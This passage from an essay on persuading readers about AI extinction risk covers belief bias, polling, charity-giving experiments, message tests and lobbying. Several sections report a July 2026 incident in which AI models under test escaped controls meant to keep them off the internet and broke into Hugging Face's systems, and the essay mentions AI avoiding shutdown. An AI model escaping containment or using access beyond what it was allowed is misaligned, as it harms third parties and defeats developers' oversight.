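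- I can't rule it out.
- So I don't know that I have hands.

Moore's side keeps the first line and reverses the rest:

- If I can't rule out that a demon is deceiving me, I don't know that I have hands.
- I do know that I have hands.
- So I can rule it out.

Both arguments are valid. Which one you accept depends on whether you are more confident about the demon or about your hands. Similarly, someone who is sure that AI won't kill everyone can conclude that at least one premise of the case for doom is false, without knowing which.

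Probabilities show how much such a reader has to give up. Suppose you give each of a valid argument's four premises a 90 percent chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 40 percent, so you have to give the conclusion at least 60 percent. If you insist that the conclusion has only a 1 percent chance, your doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99 percentage points, an average of about 25 each. To be consistent, you have to raise your estimate for the conclusion or lower your estimates for the premises, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

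### When common sense should win

Many philosophers, including William Lycan, think that science can overturn common sense but abstract argument never can. Lycan writes that metaphysics "can only throw spitballs". Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, replies that science needs philosophical premises too. Special relativity implies that two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another, with neither frame being the correct one. A rival theory makes exactly the same predictions but preserves the ordinary idea that events either happen at the same time or don't. Most physicists choose relativity because it is simpler. If they are right, the abstract principle that simpler theories are preferable has overturned common sense.

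Rinard concludes that we can't dismiss an argument merely because its conclusion conflicts with common sense. We have to compare our confidence in each premise with our confidence in the belief the argument contradicts. This is a good rule, but it makes long arguments look slightly stronger than they are, because small doubts about each premise add up. You may trust each of four premises a little more than you trust the belief that humanity will survive the century, and still reasonably suspect that one of the four is wrong.

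The belief that AI won't kill everyone is also much less secure than the belief that you have hands. It rests mainly on the fact that no technology has wiped us out and that many people who predicted the end of the world were wrong. A reader may fairly weigh this evidence against the premises. But it is weak evidence about a technology that differs from earlier ones in the respect the argument is about, and our record would look the same right up until a technology did wipe us out.

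Taking a premise back is therefore reasonable if the reader has some evidence against the conclusion and goes on to look for the faulty premise, but not if the only complaint is that the conclusion is horrible or sounds like a film. Linch tries to forestall that complaint in the essay by saying that the conclusion feels wild because the situation is wild. This may reassure readers who already half believe the conclusion, but it gives others no new reason to believe it.

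A writer can help by asking readers which premise they now doubt, and how much. Their answer often turns a vague refusal into a specific disagreement, such as whether an AI could really defeat an army. A milder conclusion also helps, because "a non-trivial chance" of disaster contradicts far fewer of the reader's beliefs than "everyone dies".

### Judging the logic by the conclusion

It can be sensible to reject a premise because you don't believe the conclusion, but it is a mistake to decide for that reason that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for people's tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, whether or not the logic is sound.

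*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) measured how belief affects judgments of logic, in three experiments with 120 students. The students had to assume that some statements were true and say whether a conclusion followed from them. For example, if no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes aren't addictive, though hardly anyone believes that. The same premises don't prove that some addictive things aren't cigarettes, though everyone knows that's true. The table gives the share of students who accepted each type of conclusion.

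| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They still took logic into account, accepting far more valid than invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable. The finding has held up. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016), 157 participants were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

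If the same thing happens with AI, about half of the readers who find the conclusion incredible may reject a valid argument for it. A reader who says "that doesn't follow" may only mean that they don't believe the conclusion. The writer can check by showing the same reader an argument of the same form about a dull subject. If the reader accepts the logic there, the trouble is the conclusion about AI, but if they reject it again, a premise may really be missing.

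Readers who already agree with the conclusion are a less obvious problem. About two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Belief bias would make these people less critical of an argument for that risk. In all three experiments, most students accepted invalid arguments when they agreed with the conclusion. Praise from friends who worry about AI therefore doesn't show that a draft's argument is valid.

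The order of the text may matter as well. Evans and colleagues recorded 48 of the students thinking aloud. When a conclusion was valid but unbelievable, students who talked only about the conclusion sided with their beliefs 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for those who started from the premises. But only about a quarter of all answers involved reasoning from the premises to the conclusion.

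This supports putting the conclusion last, so that readers think about the premises first. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the conclusion first. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the students chose where to start, and careful reasoners may begin with the premises wherever the writer puts them.

### "I can't fault it, but I don't believe it"

Other readers find no mistake in the premises or the logic and are still not persuaded. Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013, argues that this is sensible for most people.

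As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrite ancient history, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander decided that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and has deferred to the professors ever since.

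Suppose you give a strange claim a 5 percent chance of being true, and then hear a convincing argument for it. If false claims of this kind are as likely as true ones to have a convincing argument behind them, your estimate should stay at 5 percent. It should rise to about 10 percent if true claims are twice as likely to have one, and to about 34 percent if they are ten times as likely. Someone with no training in a field has little reason to think the ratio is high, especially as the people who argue for strange claims have often practised for years.

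A law student commenting on the essay gives the example of American eugenics, in which nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Pierce Butler, whom the student considers wrong about everything else, was the only dissenter, and he gave no reasons.

The defence has a drawback, which Alexander admits. If everybody refused to be argued into strange beliefs, nobody would notice when a basic belief that everyone holds is wrong. People who take arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can warn the others. In the essay, Alexander advises most people not to put this kind of trust in arguments. Three years after first posting it, Alexander wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ*, which relies on that trust from the public.

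Newcomers to AI risk are in much the same position as Alexander was with Velikovsky, because they know little about the field and clever people tell them incompatible things. Academics have been wary too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the researcher Naomi Saphra compares this wariness to the suspicion one feels towards somebody recruiting for a religion, though the article adds that safety research is now gaining traction.

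Deferring to experts works less well for AI risk than for ancient history, because the experts disagree. A reader who defers to the people in Field's survey would conclude that the risks may be overstated but that researchers should still be concerned about them. That view is some distance from both "everyone dies" and ignoring the subject.

Improving the argument won't help with a reader who distrusts all arguments of this type, and may make things worse by looking like salesmanship. It makes more sense to offer evidence the reader can check without following the argument, such as a prediction that came true or an assessment by people with no stake in the answer. Hobbhahn stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some researchers are worried, which left listeners free to draw their own conclusions, and the conversations went better.

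### Agreeing and doing nothing

The largest loss of readers may come after they have accepted the conclusion. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

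Only about 2 percent of all voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two issues, while a quarter thought extinction likely and didn't rank AI. So roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. These numbers are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no influence on which issues people put first.

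The pollsters say this is because the danger stays theoretical until people see it affect their own lives. They point to abortion, where voters disliked the idea of overturning *Roe v. Wade*, but the polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it had happened. Similarly, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. One pollster worries that only a crisis will make people care.

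There are less gloomy explanations too. The question asks only for the top two issues, so someone who can't pay the rent may name the rent even if they expect AI to be dangerous. Voters may also think politicians can't do anything about the risk. And telling a pollster that extinction is "likely" has no consequences for the person answering, so some of the 27 percent may say it without really expecting it.

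Polls since then have found widespread concern but don't show whether AI has become a higher priority. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* covers a poll in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other.

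Experts who accept the argument are often just as passive. Hobbhahn found that academics who thought AI safety a very serious problem, and knew they could contribute, rarely changed what they did because they had papers to publish and careers to protect. Advice to drop their research and work on alignment did not persuade them, but suggestions close to their existing work were more welcome.

The request should therefore be small enough for the intended reader to carry out, and one they might want to carry out. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, so a leaflet that ends by demanding a permanent ban will lose people who would have supported safety standards. Politics is also becoming an obstacle. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. The figures are now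 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A writer who tests a draft only on liberals may badly misjudge how everyone else will receive it.

### What the feedback probably means

The repairs in this table are reasonable guesses, and most still need testing. Several complaints have more than one possible cause, so a follow-up question is worth asking before rewriting anything.

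| What the reader says or does | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| "This is decades away" | An outdated picture of AI, or distrust of trend lines | Describe something AI did this year, and say whether the argument depends on a date |
| "It's only a tool" | The reader is picturing a chatbot, or is more worried about the people using it | Describe an agent working unsupervised, and agree that misuse is dangerous |
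| "We can switch it off" | The text gives no reason why the switch might fail | Explain why an AI might avoid shutdown and why people might hesitate |
| "They'll test it first" | Trust in ordinary engineering | Give a case in which monitoring missed a problem, and admit what testing does catch |
| Stops at a technical term | The writer has used a name in place of an explanation | Explain the idea in a sentence and drop the name |
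| Accepts the premises, then takes one back | The conclusion contradicts a firmer belief | Ask which premise has become doubtful, or use a milder conclusion |
| "That doesn't follow", without naming a gap | Belief bias, or a missing premise | Try the same form of argument on a dull subject |
| "Brilliant!", from someone already worried | The reader liked the conclusion and didn't check the logic | Show the draft to a sceptic |
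| "I can't fault it, but I don't believe it" | Distrust of clever arguments | Offer evidence the reader can check, link to good critics and stop pushing |
| "Terrifying", followed by nothing | No clear request, or more urgent worries | Ask for one specific thing that this reader could do this week |

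## When a story or a real incident works better

Some readers find no fault in an argument but still don't believe it, and others believe it but don't act on it. A writer may hope to reach them with a story or a real incident. An ideal test would give similar groups of people either an argument or a story, with both texts making the same point at the same length. Most existing comparisons also vary something else, such as the author, the subject or the amount of detail, which limits what a writer can conclude from them.

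### Experts and a vivid text

Field's survey of AI experts included a small experiment of this kind. Partway through, the survey software randomly gave each participant one of four readings:

- a passage by Stuart Russell that explains the worry about alignment
- a passage from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future
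- a passage from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison text

Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but neither the rise nor the differences between texts were large enough to rule out chance. Participants rated Russell's passage highest for how plausible and convincing it was. Some disliked drama, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

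Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text. If answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8, a test of this size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 points. That would be a very large effect for a few minutes of reading, so the survey could have missed a noticeable difference, in either direction, between the vivid text and Russell's.

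Even a clear winner would not have shown much about the effect of style, because the four texts also differ in author, age and subject. Experts may have preferred Russell's passage because they trusted him as the author of one of the leading AI textbooks.

### Stories and arguments about charity

Researchers have run larger experiments on charitable giving, which measure what people do with money as well as what they say. *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes one that Christopher McVey designed as a PhD student in philosophy. Participants read an argument for giving to charity, a true story, both, or a passage from a physics textbook. They then learned they had a 10 percent chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity.

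The argument resembles a short case for AI risk. Its seven numbered steps, adapted from the philosopher Peter Singer, lead to the conclusion that it is morally wrong not to donate. The story is about Mamtha, a ten-year-old girl whose family worked as slaves in a sand mine until a charity helped free them. She is now back at school and wants to be a doctor.

People who read the argument promised about $4, the same as people who read about physics. Those who read the story promised about $1 more, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference.

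Arguments did better in later experiments. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments with a wider range of texts. All the stories raised donations, by about $1 on average, but some of the arguments raised them too. The effect seemed to depend on how far a text engaged readers' emotions, imagination and interest, which an argument can also do.

The first comparison may have been unfair to arguments, because Schwitzgebel and his colleagues picked the most promising stories from about 200 on charities' websites. Arguments did better after a similar selection. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* describes a collection of 90 arguments from many contributors. In an experiment with 2,161 people, the five that looked best raised donations by about $1 out of $10. A second experiment tested all 90 on 8,982 people, and the arguments that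 mentioned children, the specific effects of a donation, or large benefits at a low cost did better than the rest. Answering counterarguments and citing experts mattered less. The successful arguments shared some of what makes Mamtha's story work, a child and a concrete result.

Two experiments compared the argument, an emotional appeal and a combination of them:

| | No appeal, or physics text | Argument | Emotional appeal | Both |
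|---|---|---|---|---|
| McVey's experiment, out of $10 | about $4 | about $4 | about $5 | about $5 |
| Lindauer and colleagues, out of $100 | $35.66 | $41.83 | $45.51 | $47.40 with the argument first, $43.94 with it second |

The second row comes from *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020), which analysed the answers of 975 Americans. The emotional appeal used a photo of one child in need and raised $3.68 more than the argument. That difference could easily be chance, because a study with groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about $9 or more. The argument raised more than no appeal, but the difference was only just significant, on a test that counts increases but not decreases. The researchers had expected the emotional appeal followed by the argument to work best, as it had in a pilot study,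 but it did slightly worse than the emotional appeal alone.

The newest of these studies gives clearer evidence for stories. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, compared a cash-grant recipient's testimony with a Singer-style argument, evaluation results, and two exercises in imagining another person's point of view. All five raised more than the control condition, and the testimony raised significantly more than any of the others.

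They also tried two versions of the evaluation, one with numbers showing that the programme was highly effective and one with numbers showing that it barely worked. Both raised about the same amount, which suggests that readers noticed the numbers without taking in what they meant. Probabilities of extinction may be different. The 5 percent in AI Impacts' expert argument may have led some people to lower their estimates, so it would be risky to assume that it makes little difference whether a leaflet gives 5 or 20 percent.

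These results may not carry over to AI. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that Mamtha's story has a victim nobody can blame and ends with her rescue, whereas the argument can feel like a scolding. The story also shows that the charity achieved something. A story about an AI catastrophe is invented, and in it billions of people die and there is often nobody left to rescue.

The experiments also measured generosity, and hardly anyone doubts that poverty exists. Their results are therefore more useful for writers whose readers accept that AI is dangerous but do nothing than for writers whose readers think AI will never have goals.

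### A story about the reader

Mamtha's story is about a stranger. *The As-If Machine*, the October 2026 study that used two comparison groups, tested whether a story about the reader's own life works better. Participants told an AI system about their circumstances. The system generated a fictional event that affected them, along with its consequences, and suggested sentences while they wrote the story.

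One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The table shows the advantage of the personal story over an expert's story and over unrelated writing, in standard deviations. An advantage of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen person from the personal-story group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 64% of the time.

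| | How close the risk felt | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellites, compared with the expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, compared with unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The personal story made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but it raised support for the policy much more in the satellite experiment. The researchers had expected this because satellite security divides people less. But they had also changed the questions, from two about science funding to seven about satellites, so some of the difference may come from better measurement. In the science experiment, only people who knew little about the subject changed their attitudes.

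That last result is encouraging for anyone writing about superintelligence, which most people know little about. But neither experiment was about AI risk or included an argument. They compared a personal story with an impersonal one, and the stories also differed in content, since the personal story about science described a delayed appointment and the expert's described a cure.

Extinction is also harder to personalise because it leaves no daily life to imagine, whereas someone can easily imagine their commute on the day the satellites fail. A writer could instead describe an earlier stage, such as the day the reader's employer discovers that it can't do without an AI system it no longer trusts.

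### An incident in place of an authority

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had not intended this, and the models did it while trying to solve the test.

The incident gave campaigners a timely real example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listening to a message turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

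The July script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the three men with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable persuasive effect, and that dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed real.

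This is the most direct evidence that an incident can persuade people who distrust appeals to authority, but it isn't strong. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and members of a focus group can influence one another. The August script also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risk sounds like Hollywood.

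The last change bears on Linch's advice to avoid sounding like science fiction. In August, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious suggests the films gave them a familiar reference point. A writer could test this by giving two groups the same account of the incident and mentioning the films to only one of them.

An account of the incident should also include the facts that make it less alarming, because readers who learn them later from a critic may feel that the writer tricked them. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

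The incident is good evidence that AI models can escape an environment meant to contain them and do something their developer never wanted, without anyone programming them to be hostile. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would have the goal of harming humanity, or would win if people resisted, so a writer still needs an argument to get from the incident to extinction.

### Leading with jobs or with extinction

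Some campaigners think text for the public shouldn't start with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a message test by the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI. In the test, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, they saw four of the messages and picked the best and the worst at making them want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

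Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and ranked last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth.

The test compared themes rather than formats, and each message was a single statement, so it can't show whether a four-step argument about extinction would do better than a scenario. The messages used different tactics, including warnings, appeals to consensus and miniature stories, but the theme mattered more. One of the worst was a one-sentence story about an AI that was a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real, though a single example is weak evidence about stories in general.

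A best-worst choice also shows only how the messages compare with each other, so one theme would come first even if none of the 18 messages made people want to act. The survey didn't check whether anyone signed a petition. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore prompt less action than its ranking suggests.

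Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes, and engage most with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research in other fields and haven't tested it on AI. They also note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction and rose only when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

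They hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against a catastrophe. They admit that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that this approach is "too clever by half", and give four reasons for speaking plainly about extinction:

- **Honesty.** An argument about something the speaker considers secondary tends to sound slightly wrong, and listeners conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something.
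- **It's unnecessary.** Soares describes dinners at which people concerned about AI cautiously mentioned terrorists, only for an elected official to reply that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping us out within three years.
- **The remedies differ.** A law against deepfakes does nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence.
- **Time may be short.** If superintelligence could be a few years away, campaigners can't spend many years working up to the subject.

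The first reason is a good one for people who would otherwise hide what they think, but it doesn't rule out starting with jobs. Someone can talk about jobs first and then say that extinction worries them more. Engagious recommends roughly this order: current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then the Hugging Face incident, then future catastrophes, and finally specific laws. The second reason rests on conversations with officials who were willing to have dinner with people concerned about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't claim expertise in politics.

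The point about remedies is the strongest, because it ties the choice to what the writer is asking for. Participants in Engagious' first round supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction, but a reader who has heard only about jobs has no reason to support a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

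The Seismic test is also more than a year old. It took place nine months before the Hugging Face incident, and extinction may seem less abstract now. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages and a few new ones about the incident would be an easy way to check.

### What lawmakers would sign

The best test of plain speaking so far comes from ControlAI, a group campaigning to prevent the development of superintelligence. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings for British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. ControlAI asked lawmakers to support a statement whose first sentence refers to "the risk of extinction from AI".

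When ControlAI showed the statement to some staffers and MPs, they all said nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement, and lgonza counts 125 by 5 May in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of the lawmakers who hadn't already given their support before a meeting, about 48.5 percent signed. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign there in July, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*.

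These results refute the staffers' prediction. They don't show that extinction works better than jobs, because ControlAI didn't ask a similar group of lawmakers to sign a statement about jobs. Several things besides the word may also explain the signatures:

- The statement doesn't ask lawmakers to say that AI could cause extinction. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk a priority.
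- The policy it asks for is binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is much milder than a ban.
- Support spread more easily after the first 40 to 50 signatures, when lawmakers began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues.
- García Martínez notes that sexualised deepfakes had made the harm from AI more visible, which led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing laws were adequate.

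The post by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and describes it as one of the fastest. The post declares a conflict of interest, because its writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. By the post's own figures, the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, recruited MPs faster. It had 87 after about 12 months, while ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months. The rest of ControlAI's 125 supporters sit in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. But the People's Pledge had wealthy, well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported, while ControlAI started with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject.

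Lawmakers can also ask questions in a briefing, which they can't do with a leaflet. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do about the problem, and García Martínez has since tried to mention practical next steps earlier in the conversation. British lawmakers also accepted a statement that cites both company heads and scientists, whereas citing company heads had failed with American conservatives. Arguments that persuade politicians in private meetings may not persuade voters, and vice versa.

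### What each format can and can't do

An argument can cover many paths to the same outcome. "The more capable side gets its way" applies whether an AI uses hacking, persuasion, money or something nobody has thought of. Readers can also see the argument's premises and say which one they reject, but it gives them nothing to picture.

A story gives readers a picture, but it can show only one path. Suppose a scenario has ten turns, and each is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot then has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Adding detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. This isn't a flaw if the writer says the story is only an example, because the general danger includes every other path too.

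Critics can still attack the details, as Kraus did with the story of Sable. Such criticism is useful when a detail represents a premise of the argument. For example, a critic who notices that the plot works only because nobody guards a laboratory has found a real assumption about how well people would defend themselves. If the critic only dislikes the name of the AI company, the writer can change it without affecting the argument. Before publishing a story, a writer can check, for each turn in the plot, whether the danger would remain if that turn went differently.

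Nobody can call a real incident impossible, and a reader who distrusts clever arguments can check it in a newspaper or in the company's own report. But unlike the other two formats, a real incident can show only what AI has done so far. A sceptic may even find it reassuring that the immediate harm was limited when the models broke into a company.

Writers can choose between a story and a real incident based on what the reader asks. A story helps a reader who asks "How would it even do that?", and an incident helps one who asks "Has anything like this ever happened?" If the reader says the plot is far-fetched, the writer should go back to the argument, because another plot will have the same problem.

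### Combining them

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines an argument with a story. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released a video based on the book. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, the video presents a new version of the book's scenario. It draws on a five-hour interview with Soares. It also uses interviews with a member of Congress, a former senior AI adviser to Donald Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who react to the book's claims in very different ways.

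This arrangement makes up for some of the weaknesses of a story. Viewers who doubt the scenario also hear the reasoning behind it and some of the most important criticisms. The video then argues that humanity can cope, as it has so far with nuclear weapons on high alert, and directs viewers to a web page with things they could do next. Aric, the presenter, finished the book more worried than when he started it, but one person's reaction to the book doesn't show how the video affects its audience.

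In the charity experiments, McVey found no gain from adding an argument to a story, and Lindauer and colleagues found no significant gain from combining the two in either order. Each format covers questions the other leaves unanswered, which is a better reason to combine them than an expected gain in persuasion.

Even a short text has room for an incident and an argument. This one has 101 words:

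> In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, but it didn't intend this. The immediate harm was limited. Companies are now trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and nobody can reliably set its goals or check them. If a system like that pursued a goal that conflicted with ours, it could be far harder to stop. You can ask your representative to support a law that makes companies report such incidents and let outsiders test their most powerful systems.

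The first half gives the reader something to check, including the facts a critic would bring up. The second half contains most of the 60-word case in milder language, and the request is small enough for a reader to carry out today. The text doesn't explain why an AI's goals would conflict with ours, which was also the most serious omission when the longer case was cut to 60 words. The incident partly fills the gap because it shows models doing something harmful to pass a test. A writer with another 50 words would do better to explain that connection before adding a second incident.
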